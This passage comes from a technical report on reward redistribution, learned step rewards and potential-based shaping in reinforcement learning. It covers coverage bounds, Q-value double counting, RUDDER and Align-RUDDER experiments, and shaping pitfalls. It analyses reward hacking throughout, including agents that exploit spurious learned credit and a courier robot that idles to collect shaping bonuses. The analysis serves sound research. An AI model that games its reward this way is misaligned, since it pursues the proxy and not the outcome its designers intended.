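A policy trained on the fitted rewards can fall short of the best one by about twice the error bound, plus any shortfall left by the training algorithm. But training may choose any policy that scores well under the model, so C must now be the largest coefficient among all such policies. Jia and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic algorithm, which keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. For this algorithm, the data need to cover only the best policy, because actions that are rare in the data get low worst-case scores.

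*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that this difference can persist as the sample grows. In one problem with four actions, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any sample size n above one. A pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Errors that cancel, and why text is harder

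Theorem 1 needs coverage only of single steps, which is surprising because a model can overestimate the reward for one step by 0.3 and underestimate a later one by 0.3, and the errors cancel in the total. A new policy might take the first step but not the second, and its estimated total would then be too high.

Suppose, however, that two routes lead into a junction and two lead out, and that the data contain all four combinations. If the model predicts every total correctly but overstates the reward for one route in by 0.3, it must understate the reward for both routes out by 0.3, and so must overstate the other route in by 0.3 as well. Every policy that passes through the junction takes one route in and one route out, so the two errors cancel and no policy gains from them. The errors are equivalent to shaping rewards derived from a potential of 0.3 at the junction, which cancel for the same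 reason.

Jia and colleagues prove an approximate version of this argument. If the prediction errors before or after a frequently visited state varied much, some predicted totals would clearly differ from the recorded ones. The argument relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Data on separate halves of a route can therefore support conclusions about combinations of halves that the data policy rarely produced.

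The coverage coefficient can be much smaller for single steps than for whole sequences. Suppose an episode consists of 20 two-way choices, the state records only how many choices the agent has made, and the data policy chooses at random. A policy that always picks the first option has a coverage coefficient of 2 for single steps, because it picks that option twice as often as the data policy does. For whole sequences the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

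A language model gets no such saving when each token is an action. The state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and there are no junctions. Jia and colleagues remark that coverage of states and actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, because the last state contains the trajectory. Their remark is about direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, but the same reason applies to any reward model that treats tokens as actions.

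This makes the bound much less reassuring. If training makes each token of some answer 1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. For a 30,000-token answer, the same change multiplies the probability by a 130-digit number. The factor H^(3/2) still grows slowly with length, but C can grow exponentially, and no realistic amount of data can make up for that.

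Perhaps different wordings with the same meaning should count as one state, which would bring the junctions back. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models reasoning this way and finds another obstacle. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the outcome's information about an early step decays exponentially with the distance between them. In a chip manufacturing example, 10,000 final tests can identify faults up to about 47 stages back if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, and about 72 stages back if it preserves 90%. Emadi states that Jia and colleagues' equivalence does not apply in this setting because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps.

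A penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit the damage. Language-model training often uses a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a whole answer's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the best policy under the penalised reward makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. With β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, however long the answer is. But the limit depends on the range of the reward used in training. If a model's step scores can add up to 5, the limit rises to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

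*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound for training with such a penalty. The loss from using an inaccurate reward is at most proportional to the variance of the reward's error on the sampled answers times a coverage ratio for whole answers. A constant error has no variance, so it causes no loss. But the samples must cover the policies that result from the learned reward, the true reward and every weighted average of the two.

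### A model that fits every total and still misleads

Designers can also refit the model on episodes from the current policy as that policy changes. This improves coverage of what the agent already does, but it may never provide evidence about the alternatives. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which this happens. The agent's first action makes no difference, and at the second step it chooses between actions A and B. The regression has two candidate reward functions.

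| | Step one | Step two, A | Step two, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong model | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has only chosen B has seen totals of 0.39, which both candidates fit perfectly. If the regression returns the wrong candidate, B looks better, so the agent chooses B again and learns nothing new. Chen and colleagues prove that this can continue forever, even with an optimistic algorithm, which explores by favouring actions with high plausible returns. The agent's return then stays 0.01 below the best policy's.

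Compensation would not help while the agent keeps choosing B, because the model's totals are already exact on every episode the agent sees. A single trial of A would help, because A returns 0.40 and the wrong model predicts 0.38. Chen and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem by fitting the rewards and the value function together, so it can be optimistic about both.

They also show that totals can hide information that step rewards would reveal. In another two-step task, the first reward gives a hint about how close the action was to a hidden target, and the second reward cancels the hint. Every action except the correct one has the same expected total. An agent that sees step rewards can use the hints to find the target in a number of episodes that grows roughly with the square of the task's dimension. An agent that sees only totals must search for the correct action among exponentially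 many. This result is compatible with Theorem 1 because no data policy can cover that many actions well.

### Advantages as step rewards

A designer can estimate how much each action improves the expected outcome of some fixed policy μ (mu), instead of fitting rewards to totals. Designers commonly do this by letting μ finish the episode many times from the same point and averaging the outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that these improvements, called advantages, are valid step rewards for any μ, even a bad one.

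The advantage of an action is the expected value of its reward plus V(next state), minus V(current state), where V is the value function of μ. When a different policy π collects these advantages over an episode, the state values cancel as potentials do in shaping. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state, which is J(μ), are left:

expected sum of advantages under π = J(π) − J(μ).

This is the performance difference lemma, a standard result from 2002. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, a policy that maximises the sum of advantages also maximises the true return. As in return-equivalence, the whole ranking of policies is preserved. Adding exact advantages to the outcome reward with a positive weight also preserves the ranking, because the weighted sum is an increasing function of J(π).

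Theorem 6 extends this to estimated advantages. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimates on some reference distribution of states and actions, and let C now be the largest coverage ratio of any policy relative to that distribution. A policy that maximises the estimated advantages then loses at most

2 × H × ε × √C,

plus any shortfall from the training algorithm. (The printed theorem uses ε for the mean squared error, but its proof requires ε² there.) With 10 steps, C = 100 and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 2, twice the full range of returns. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would take an error of 0.0005. The exact advantage is safe without any coverage, but an estimate of it needs coverage of every policy.

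In text there is a way around this condition. Adding a token to a text always produces the same new text, so the transitions are deterministic. If the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of every token but the last is

V(text with the token) − V(text without it),

which is a difference of potentials. For the last token it is the outcome minus V(text before it). Exact advantages are therefore the outcome reward plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential and a final potential of zero.

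Suppose μ has a 40% chance of solving a problem given only the prompt, 60% after the first step and 30% after the second, and the third step completes a correct answer. The advantages are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.7, which sum to 0.6, the outcome of 1 minus the initial 0.4. Now suppose a model overestimates the chance after the first step as 90%. The estimated advantages become 0.5, −0.6 and 0.7. The error has moved 0.3 of credit from the second step to the first, but the sum is still 0.6.

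This protection depends on how the model produces its scores. A model that estimates each advantage directly may give the first step 0.5 without changing the others, for a total of 0.9. If it overrates every filler sentence by 0.05, 20 of them add 1.0 to the total, as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. A model that estimates values and takes their differences cannot make this kind of error if the last step uses the true outcome. If the last step uses the model's own prediction for the finished answer, the credits add up to that prediction minus a constant, so the policy trains on a learned reward instead of the true one.

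Transitions are no longer deterministic when a language model uses tools or talks to a person, because the reply may vary. The performance difference lemma still holds, but the change in value from one state to the next now depends partly on which reply comes back. The advantage averages over the possible replies, so it equals the change in value only in expectation.

### Why Q-values fail

Some methods instead reward each step with its Q-value, such as the share of continuations from that step that reach a correct answer. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding steps this way can select the wrong policy even when the Q-values are exact.

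The counterexample has two steps. The agent first goes left or right and receives no reward. On the left, its second action earns 1 or 0, and on the right it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The best policy goes left and earns 1. The fixed policy μ also goes left, but it takes the worse second action on either side. Under μ, going left therefore has a Q-value of 0 and going right has a Q-value of 1/2.

| Route, with the better second action | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
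|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses 1/3. The sum includes the reward on the right twice, once when it is expected and again when it arrives. Advantages subtract the expected reward before adding the actual one, so their sums match the true returns here, where μ itself earns 0.

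Double counting also favours long answers. If a step's score is the chance of success after it, four steps at 90% add up to 3.6, while ten steps at 50% add up to 5. This happens even when the scores are exact, so more data or better coverage would not help. The failure depends on adding the scores. Within a single state, Q-values and advantages differ only by a constant, so an algorithm that only compares the next actions ranks them the same way with either.

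### When a proxy is unhackable

The bounds so far limit how much a policy can lose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it cannot lose anything. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ.

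In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice to clean each room is fixed, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. The proxy then ranks cleaning only the attic half the time, which scores 0.5 on both rewards, above always cleaning only the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

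Their Theorem 1 generalizes this to tasks with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current transition. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities stays in the set. On any such set, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank the policies in the same order, unless at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

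A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal returns lie on flat surfaces. If the surfaces for the two rewards are not parallel, a small change to some policy will raise one return and lower the other. The same is true within the set of policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, and within the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets also contain open sets.

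The result reverses for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Large neural networks fall between these cases. Their action probabilities vary continuously, but a network may be unable to represent every small change in them, and Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise infinite policy sets that contain no open subset.

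Exact redistribution and exact advantages pass this test because they preserve the whole ranking of policies. A fitted replacement reward almost never will, since any error that reverses the order of two policies makes it hackable, even if their returns are 0.500 and 0.501. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. They recommend treating learned rewards as a way to find a policy, and validating that policy before deployment.

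*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hackability that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

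With this threshold, an error bound can rule out hacking. Suppose the model's predicted return is within 0.05 of the true return for both the base policy and the trained one. If the trained policy's predicted return is 0.12 higher, its true return is at least 0.12 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.02 higher. The data cover the base policy well if that policy collected them, but the bound is hard to establish for the trained policy.

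### Which signals the proofs protect

When a learned reward is added to the true outcome reward, the loss in true return can be bounded. Let w be the weight on the model's scores, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest expected score total that any policy can reach. The best policy for the combined reward loses at most w × B of true return, because a larger loss would outweigh any gain in scores. This bound doesn't depend on data coverage, but it is useful only if B is small. If the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, B may be unbounded.

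For each signal, the table shows what the policy maximises and what coverage the proofs require for the policy to be close to the best.

| Step signal | What the policy maximises | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| Exact redistribution | True return | None |
| Changes in a learned value, with the true outcome at the end | True return minus a constant | None |
| Exact advantages of a fixed policy | True return minus a constant | None |
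| Estimated advantages | The model's total | All policies |
| Rewards fitted to totals | The model's total | All policies that training might choose, or only the best one with a pessimistic algorithm |
| Q-values | A sum that counts future rewards repeatedly | No coverage is sufficient |
| Added learned reward | True return plus the model's total | None if w × B is small |

A "None" entry refers to the ranking of policies and does not guarantee that training finds the best one. For long language model answers, the results in rows that require coverage of many policies offer little protection unless something else, such as a KL penalty on a bounded reward, keeps the policy close to its data.

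## Experiments with learned redistribution in grid worlds and games

Whether the proofs apply to a trained agent depends on its implementation. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks with known solutions and then on Atari video games, and other researchers later re-ran or adapted the method. Learned credit often sped up learning in these experiments, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether it changes the agent's final behavior, because nearly all of them report only the true return.

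### Small tasks with known solutions

In RUDDER's small tasks, the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, and only the credit model is a neural network. This model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads an episode step by step and stores events in an internal memory.

In the first task, the agent can defuse a time bomb for a large but uncertain reward or run away for small, certain rewards. The second, called The Choice, is an abstract version of watch repair in which the first action determines the average return and the rest is random. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER solved The Choice in about 3,500 episodes on average. Monte Carlo learning, which averages whole returns, needed 10,900, and Q-learning, which passes value estimates back from step to step, needed 66,100. With a delay of 35 steps, RUDDER needed only about 3,900 episodes, while Monte Carlo learning needed 50,500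 and Q-learning needed 383,400.

The third task, Trace-Back, compares RUDDER with shaping. The agent starts in the middle of a 15 by 15 grid and makes 20 moves. If its first two moves are up and then right, it receives −50 immediately and 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. From the third move on, the agent moves randomly regardless of its actions, so only the first two choices matter. At the second move, the correct action gives 100 less immediate reward but a return that is 50 higher.

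Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with two standard step-by-step methods, Q(λ) and SARSA(λ), with and without shaping. The shaping was either ordinary potential-based shaping, look-ahead advice, or look-back advice, which compares the potential of the current action with that of the previous one. The potentials were not written by a designer but built from RUDDER's own redistribution. The three potentials were the credit for the current step, the expected sum of credits still to come, and the LSTM's prediction of the return. The ranges below cover all three.

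| Method | Mean episodes to solve Trace-Back |
|---|---|
| RUDDER (two versions) | 1,049 and 1,159 |
| Look-back advice | 35,852 to 113,873 |
| Potential-based shaping | 170,455 to 189,870 |
| Look-ahead advice | 181,974 to 210,030 |
| Q(λ) without shaping | 186,874 |
| SARSA(λ) without shaping | 273,061 |

Ordinary shaping reduced the number of episodes Q(λ) needed by at most 9%, and with one potential learning was slightly slower. The shaped agents kept the original reward, so they still had to propagate the reward of 150 back through 18 random moves unless the potential did so. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain that when RUDDER had already solved the task, the LSTM's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as values. They also left out Monte Carlo learning, which they say solves Trace-Back very quickly.

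The comparison therefore shows that RUDDER used its learned credit better than shaping did. It does not compare learned credit with a designer's potential, which could have done very well here. The state in Trace-Back records whether the agent has secured the delayed reward. If a designer assigned a potential of 150 to states where it has, and 0 to all others, including the end, moving right at the second step would earn −50 + 150 = 100 immediately, against 50 for the alternatives. The last step would earn 150 − 150 = 0. The immediate reward would then be enough to identify the correct choice.

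Trace-Back can also reveal little about exploitation of learned credit, because it has only two possible returns, 100 and 50, and no loop in which an agent could collect credit repeatedly. An agent that followed false credit would stay at a return of 50 and count as a slow learner.

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, re-ran the watch-repair problem with a stricter score, counting how often the agent made the decision known to be correct. The task had four brands of watch and a single decision, whether to repair, followed by 50 steps on which the agent's actions had no effect. Based on the average costs in the set-up, repairing gains about 3.5 on two brands and loses about 1.5 on the other two. The right decision is hard to see because accidents in transport change the return of a repaired watch by about 11 in a typical episode.

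RUDDER reached 95% correct decisions with all 20 random seeds, in 3,327 episodes on average. Selvakumar's method, which tests statistically which parts of the state the agent controls, averaged 1,532. The RUDDER version in this study gives the agent only the scaled changes in prediction, so the credits equal the true return only approximately. This learned replacement reward still led to the right decisions. But each run stopped as soon as the agent reached 95%, so the study does not show whether further training on the same credits would have made the agent's decisions worse.

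### The Atari scores

Atari games are a harder test because the agent sees only the screen and both the policy and the credit model are neural networks. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games. They trained each agent for 200 million frames with three seeds per game. They tuned the settings for PPO alone and reused them for RUDDER. Both agents used RUDDER's exploration strategy, so the comparison isolates the effect of redistribution fairly well.

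RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and slower on 20. Over the last ten plays of each game in training, RUDDER scored higher on 29 games and PPO on 23, but the 23 include three (Pong, Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge) in which the two finished level or within a point. Without those three, the split is 29 to 20. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general advantage. The differences on individual games are often large, however. The table includes the four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose because their rewards are delayed, followed by four on which RUDDER did worse.

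| Game | Final score, PPO alone | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 |

In Bowling, points arrive only after the ball hits the pins, and the redistribution moved credit to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen, which earns no points by itself.

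"Faster learning" here means a higher average score over all of training, not reaching a given score sooner. An agent that ends far ahead will usually also have the higher average, but in a few games the agent with the higher average had the lower final score. In Demon Attack, RUDDER's average was 61% higher than PPO's, but its final score was 14% lower. In Assault, RUDDER's average was 27% lower and its final score was 9% higher.

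### What unequal final scores mean

If redistribution changed only the speed of learning, agents trained with and without it should reach the same score given enough training. The Atari agents did not, but this does not contradict RUDDER's theorem, which concerns the best possible policies, because neither agent is likely to have found one. Many of the runs may have ended before the agents finished learning, in which case the final scores still reflect how fast they learned.

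Longer training would not necessarily close the gap. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that training can settle on a policy that is only locally stable. Redistribution can change which of these policies the agent reaches, even if it leaves the best policy unchanged, because it alters the early updates, and the early policy determines which episodes the agent learns from next. PPO alone seems to have been stuck in Bowling, where its final score of 56 was below its average of 61.5 over training.

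The same mechanism can make the result worse. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of RUDDER's failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout and overfitted to the first levels in Qbert. In Double Dunk, the LSTM could predict the return from later states, so the earlier actions that had caused it received no credit, a problem they call explaining away. In Hero, where the score fell by more than half, they found spurious redistributed rewards.

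Spurious rewards arise when the model's prediction changes but the true expected return does not. If the expected return stays at 5 but the model predicts 5, then 6, then 5 again, one step receives a credit of 1 and the next −1. The two cancel in the total, but a learner that relies on immediate credit will favour the first action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly because its prediction tends to stay constant until it stores a new event, whereas an ordinary feedforward network has to predict the return afresh at every step. The result in Hero shows that this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

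### Which reward the Atari agent trained on

The theorem would apply directly to the Atari agent if its credits added up to the game's true rewards. In theory, RUDDER's compensation term ensures this. Arjona-Medina and colleagues discuss the term again in the appendix but do not include it in their description of the Atari training, where the redistributed reward is just the change in the LSTM's prediction. The agent can use these credits while a game is still running, whereas the compensation requires the final return.

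The Atari agent has a different safeguard. It estimates one advantage from the original rewards and another from the redistributed rewards, and trains on a weighted average of the two. The weight on the redistributed part depends on the model's error, the gap between its last prediction and the actual return. Rewards are scaled so that the largest return seen so far counts as 10. On this scale,

weight = 1 − error / 2,

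with a minimum of zero. A perfect prediction gives the redistributed reward all the weight, an error of 0.5 gives it three quarters, and an error of 2 or more switches it off.

In this report's terms, the agent trained on a mixture of the true reward and a learned replacement reward. If the weight on the learned reward is set by the error in each episode, then when the model overrates an episode by e, the mixture overrates it by e × (1 − e/2). This distortion is largest when e is 1, where it reaches 0.5, or 5% of the largest return, because larger errors reduce the weight quickly. This fairly tight limit may help explain why the agent did well on so many games without compensation.

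However, the limit covers only the total. The weight depends only on the last prediction, so a model that predicts the return perfectly but credits the wrong steps keeps full influence. This safeguard can miss errors like the spurious rewards in Hero.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues make a further approximation to save computing time in long games. They redistribute reward within chunks of about 500 frames and treat the start of each chunk as the start of a new episode. If a chunk ends before the game does, the LSTM learns to predict the chunk's own reward plus the value function's estimate of the reward still to come.

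An invented example shows how this affects the guarantee. A game lasts two chunks, with a reward of 3 in the first and 5 in the second. If the value estimate at the boundary is correct, the first chunk's target is 3 + 5 = 8 and the second's is 5. The credits for the whole game then add up to 13 instead of 8, because the 5 is counted in both the boundary estimate and the second chunk's reward. Subtracting the boundary estimate at the start of the second chunk would restore the total, as in potential-based shaping, but the description of the training includes no such step. An error in the estimate also changes the credits, so an estimate of 9 instead of 5 would raise the total to 17.

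The data for the credit model were limited as well. It trained on a buffer of at most 128 chunks, or about 65,000 steps, while the agent took 50 million steps. The chunks were chosen for large prediction errors and unusual returns. Some came from actors that explored more widely than the policy, which helps the model evaluate actions that the policy rarely takes. Because of these approximations, the Atari scores are evidence about a useful practical method, but they cannot confirm or refute a claim about exact redistribution.

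### Training on the learned reward alone

In randomized return decomposition, Ren and colleagues train the policy only on step rewards fitted to the observed returns. Fitting to every step of a long episode would take a lot of computation, so they sample 64 steps from an episode of up to 1,000 and scale the sum of their predicted rewards up to the full length. They prove that this sampling adds a penalty on rewards that vary a lot within an episode. Many sets of step rewards can fit the same total, and the penalty favours the smoother ones, which makes a large false reward on a single step less likely.

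Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that have to run in a fixed direction. These tasks normally give a reward at every step, but the researchers hid those rewards and gave the agent only their sum at the end. They then trained the agent on the fitted rewards and scored it on the true sum, with 30 runs per task. The method generally learned faster and reached higher true returns than the alternatives, including RUDDER. A version without the smoothness penalty did worse on most tasks. They also tested the method on four Atari games, with five runs per game. It beat all the alternatives on three games, but on Road Runner it did worse than a much simpler scheme that spreads each return evenly over the episode's steps.

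This is the best evidence in this group against the view that a policy will soon exploit any learned dense reward. The agent had no other reward to follow, yet its true return rose. Two features of the design helped. The hidden return was a sum of step rewards, as the model assumed. The agent also kept adding new episodes to the data with their true totals, so if it found a behaviour that the model overrated, the next updates could correct the model. The experiment would have lacked one of these protections if success had depended on a combination of steps, or if the model had stayed fixed during training.

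Ren and colleagues also sampled 1,000 steps from the first million steps of training and plotted the learned reward for each against the distance the body moved forward. The two correlated strongly, which supports the model for the agent's usual behaviour. The correlation could still miss a rare movement that earns a high reward without making progress, which is how an exploit would begin.

The comparison with delayed reward also measures more than learning speed, because the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. At the start of an episode, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so an agent trained on the original reward has almost no incentive to pursue it. Moving the reward earlier gives it more weight, which brings the training objective closer to the undiscounted score that Ren and colleagues report. Redistribution therefore changes the objective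 of training as well as its speed.

### Credit from demonstrations

*Align-RUDDER* replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that protein sequences share. The method aligns successful demonstrations to find their common events, and a new episode earns credit as it matches more of this pattern. It keeps the correction at the end, so the credits add up exactly to the original return.

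The paper first tests the credits themselves in a corridor where the agent must fetch a key and open a chest. It counts an important event as detected if its credit exceeds the average credit in the episode. After training on two to ten episodes, alignment detected 96% of these events and RUDDER's LSTM detected 46%. The test does not penalise a model for also crediting irrelevant steps, so a high rate does not rule out spurious rewards.

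Experiments in two grid worlds, one with four rooms and one with eight, measured how many episodes the agent needed to reach 80% of the demonstrations' average return. With ten demonstrations or fewer, Align-RUDDER was significantly faster than every other method tested, including RUDDER. With 50 or 100, it was not significantly faster than ordinary Q-learning that starts from a copy of the demonstrated behaviour. These results measure only learning speed, since every run had the same target.

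The harder test was mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft. This requires a long series of tools and materials, and only the diamond earned a reward. The method divided the task into 31 sub-tasks and trained a separate agent for each, first by imitation and then with PPO. It obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, which corresponds to an average success rate of about 80% per sub-task. No method in the competition for this task had obtained one.

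Each of these agents received a reward for finishing its own sub-task. The correction preserves the return of the whole episode, but it does not ensure that the best way to finish one sub-task is also best for the next. An agent could use up wood that a later one needs. This problem would show up in how often the agents obtain a diamond, but not in the success rates for each sub-task.

*Align-RUDDER* explains that if the demonstrations share no events, the correction carries the whole reward and the agent faces the original delayed reward again. Exact redistribution then fails because learning is slow. The paper correctly adds that alignment errors do not change the best policies, but its agent in the grid worlds learned from immediate credit. A correction at the end does not stop such a learner from choosing a step with too much credit, as the repair example in the section on exact redistribution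 showed.

### Failures that a score cannot explain

*Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) compares RUDDER with other methods in grid worlds where the agent has to find keys and open doors in the right order. RUDDER learned slowly and unevenly on one task. On another, it did not train with any seed because its LSTM became numerically unstable. This was a failure of the credit model, with no sign that the agent had found something to exploit.

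The paper's own method learned faster and more reliably. It uses a language model to write a reward formula for each subgoal, then redistributes that reward instead of the game's. Even a perfect redistribution would therefore preserve the total of the language model's reward, so the specification risk of hand shaping would return, with a language model writing the reward instead of a person.

In most of these studies, the cause of a low score is harder to identify. The agent may have learned badly, or it may be collecting learned credit that does not match the game's rewards, and only a plot of its learned credit alongside its true return would show which. High scores are easier to interpret, because an agent that more than triples its Bowling score cannot be spending most of its time collecting credit that does not raise the score, although it may still spend some of its time that way.

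A direct search for exploits would go further by freezing the credit model, training a new policy on it for a long time, and inspecting the episodes where the predicted return is high but the true return is low. Arjona-Medina and colleagues came closest when they examined individual games after training and found the spurious rewards in Hero. But they were trying to explain poor scores, so similar habits in agents with good scores could have gone unnoticed.

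## How potential-based shaping works in practice

The Atari agent in RUDDER trained without the compensation term that RUDDER's theorem relies on. Potential-based shaping is a fair comparison because it has the same kind of guarantee and researchers have implemented it since 1999. Ordinary training set-ups often violate the conditions of its proof too.

### When a time limit ends the episode

Most training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, H, whether or not the agent has finished the task. The bonuses then add γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) to the return (see the section on exact redistribution). Because the episode can end in any state the agent can occupy at step H, the agent can raise its shaped return by being in a state with high Φ at that step.

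Suppose a courier robot earns a discounted return of 1 for handing over a parcel and driving back to the depot. The designer sets the potential to 5 outside the customer's door and to 0 at the depot, where the robot starts. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of H = 100 steps, γᴴ is 0.366. A robot that drives to the door and waits there until time runs out gets 0.366 × 5 = 1.83, while one that delivers the parcel and returns gets 1. With a limit of 500 steps, γᴴ is 0.0066 and waiting earns 0.03, so delivering the parcel and returning is the better choice.

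Canonaco and colleagues turn this observation into a rule for tasks where rewards and potentials are never negative. The best policy stays the best if

γᴴ × (largest potential + largest reward / (1 − γ))

is smaller than the difference in return between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.99, a largest potential and reward of 1, and a difference of 0.01, episodes must last at least 918 steps. They also prove that the leftover term does no harm in tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal, provided that the comparison covers only policies that reach it within the limit. Those policies all end in the same state. A policy that runs out of time still collects the potential of wherever it stopped.

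Grześ's remedy of setting the potential to zero in the last state of the episode also works here. The waiting robot then receives 0 − 5 = −5 on its last step, which cancels what it gained by driving to the door.

Another solution is to treat the time limit as an interruption, as some algorithms do by adding a critic's estimate of the future return from the last state. A critic trained on shaped rewards estimates the true value minus the potential, so an accurate estimate cancels the leftover term.

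### Potentials and initial Q-values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping a simple Q-learning agent has the same effect as changing its initial Q-values. An agent that receives shaping and starts with every Q-value at zero makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ(s). Their Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), so both agents prefer the same action in each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against extending this result to neural networks or to policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values.

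On this account, a bad potential is a bad first guess that experience corrects. Even a good potential may not help much if the rest of the set-up does not suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a 25 by 25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal value of each state. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1 it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When they start at 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, a poor action that the agent tries first can look better than the untried ones.

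Setting initial Q-values is difficult in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. Adding c to every potential changes each bonus by γc − c. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 from every potential raises the reward for each step by 1. The potential must still be zero at the end, so the reward for the last step rises by 100 instead, and the ranking of policies does not change.

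One study tested different constants in two standard control problems, with a neural network that estimates Q-values and ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. With constants that lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged, the agent learned faster and reached a better policy than it did without shaping. With any constant that raised the reward per step, the agent dropped the pole almost at once.

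The timing of the rewards may explain this. If each step gives an extra reward of 1, dropping the pole gives an extra 100 immediately. Keeping it up is worth as much in extra rewards over the long run, and brings the true reward as well, but the agent must first learn to predict those later rewards.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The potential was the car's speed. Shifting the potential by a constant that added 1 to the reward at each step, cancelling the penalty, gave the best results. The agent solved the task reliably only with this shift or with the unshifted potential.

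Setting the final potential to zero caused problems in another of Müller and Kudenko's grid worlds, where each step gave a reward of −1. The recommended shift lowered every potential by about 20, so the last step of an episode gave a bonus of about 20, even if the agent had run out of time. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The bonuses still cancelled over each episode, but the agent's Q-table didn't include the time, so the agent attributed the timeout bonus to the square. Müller and Kudenko expect such runs to recover eventually through random exploration, but they did not within the 250,000 steps of training.

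### A running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared hand shaping and potential-based shaping on a much larger problem, a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The baseline reward rose when the robot followed commanded speeds and turns, and fell when it fell over, moved jerkily or used high torque. The researchers wrote three shaping rewards, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. One group of agents received these rewards directly at every step. Another received only the changes in them, so that each shaping reward served as a potential. A third group had no shaping. Each group had ten training runs, and the researchers compared the groups on the baseline reward alone.

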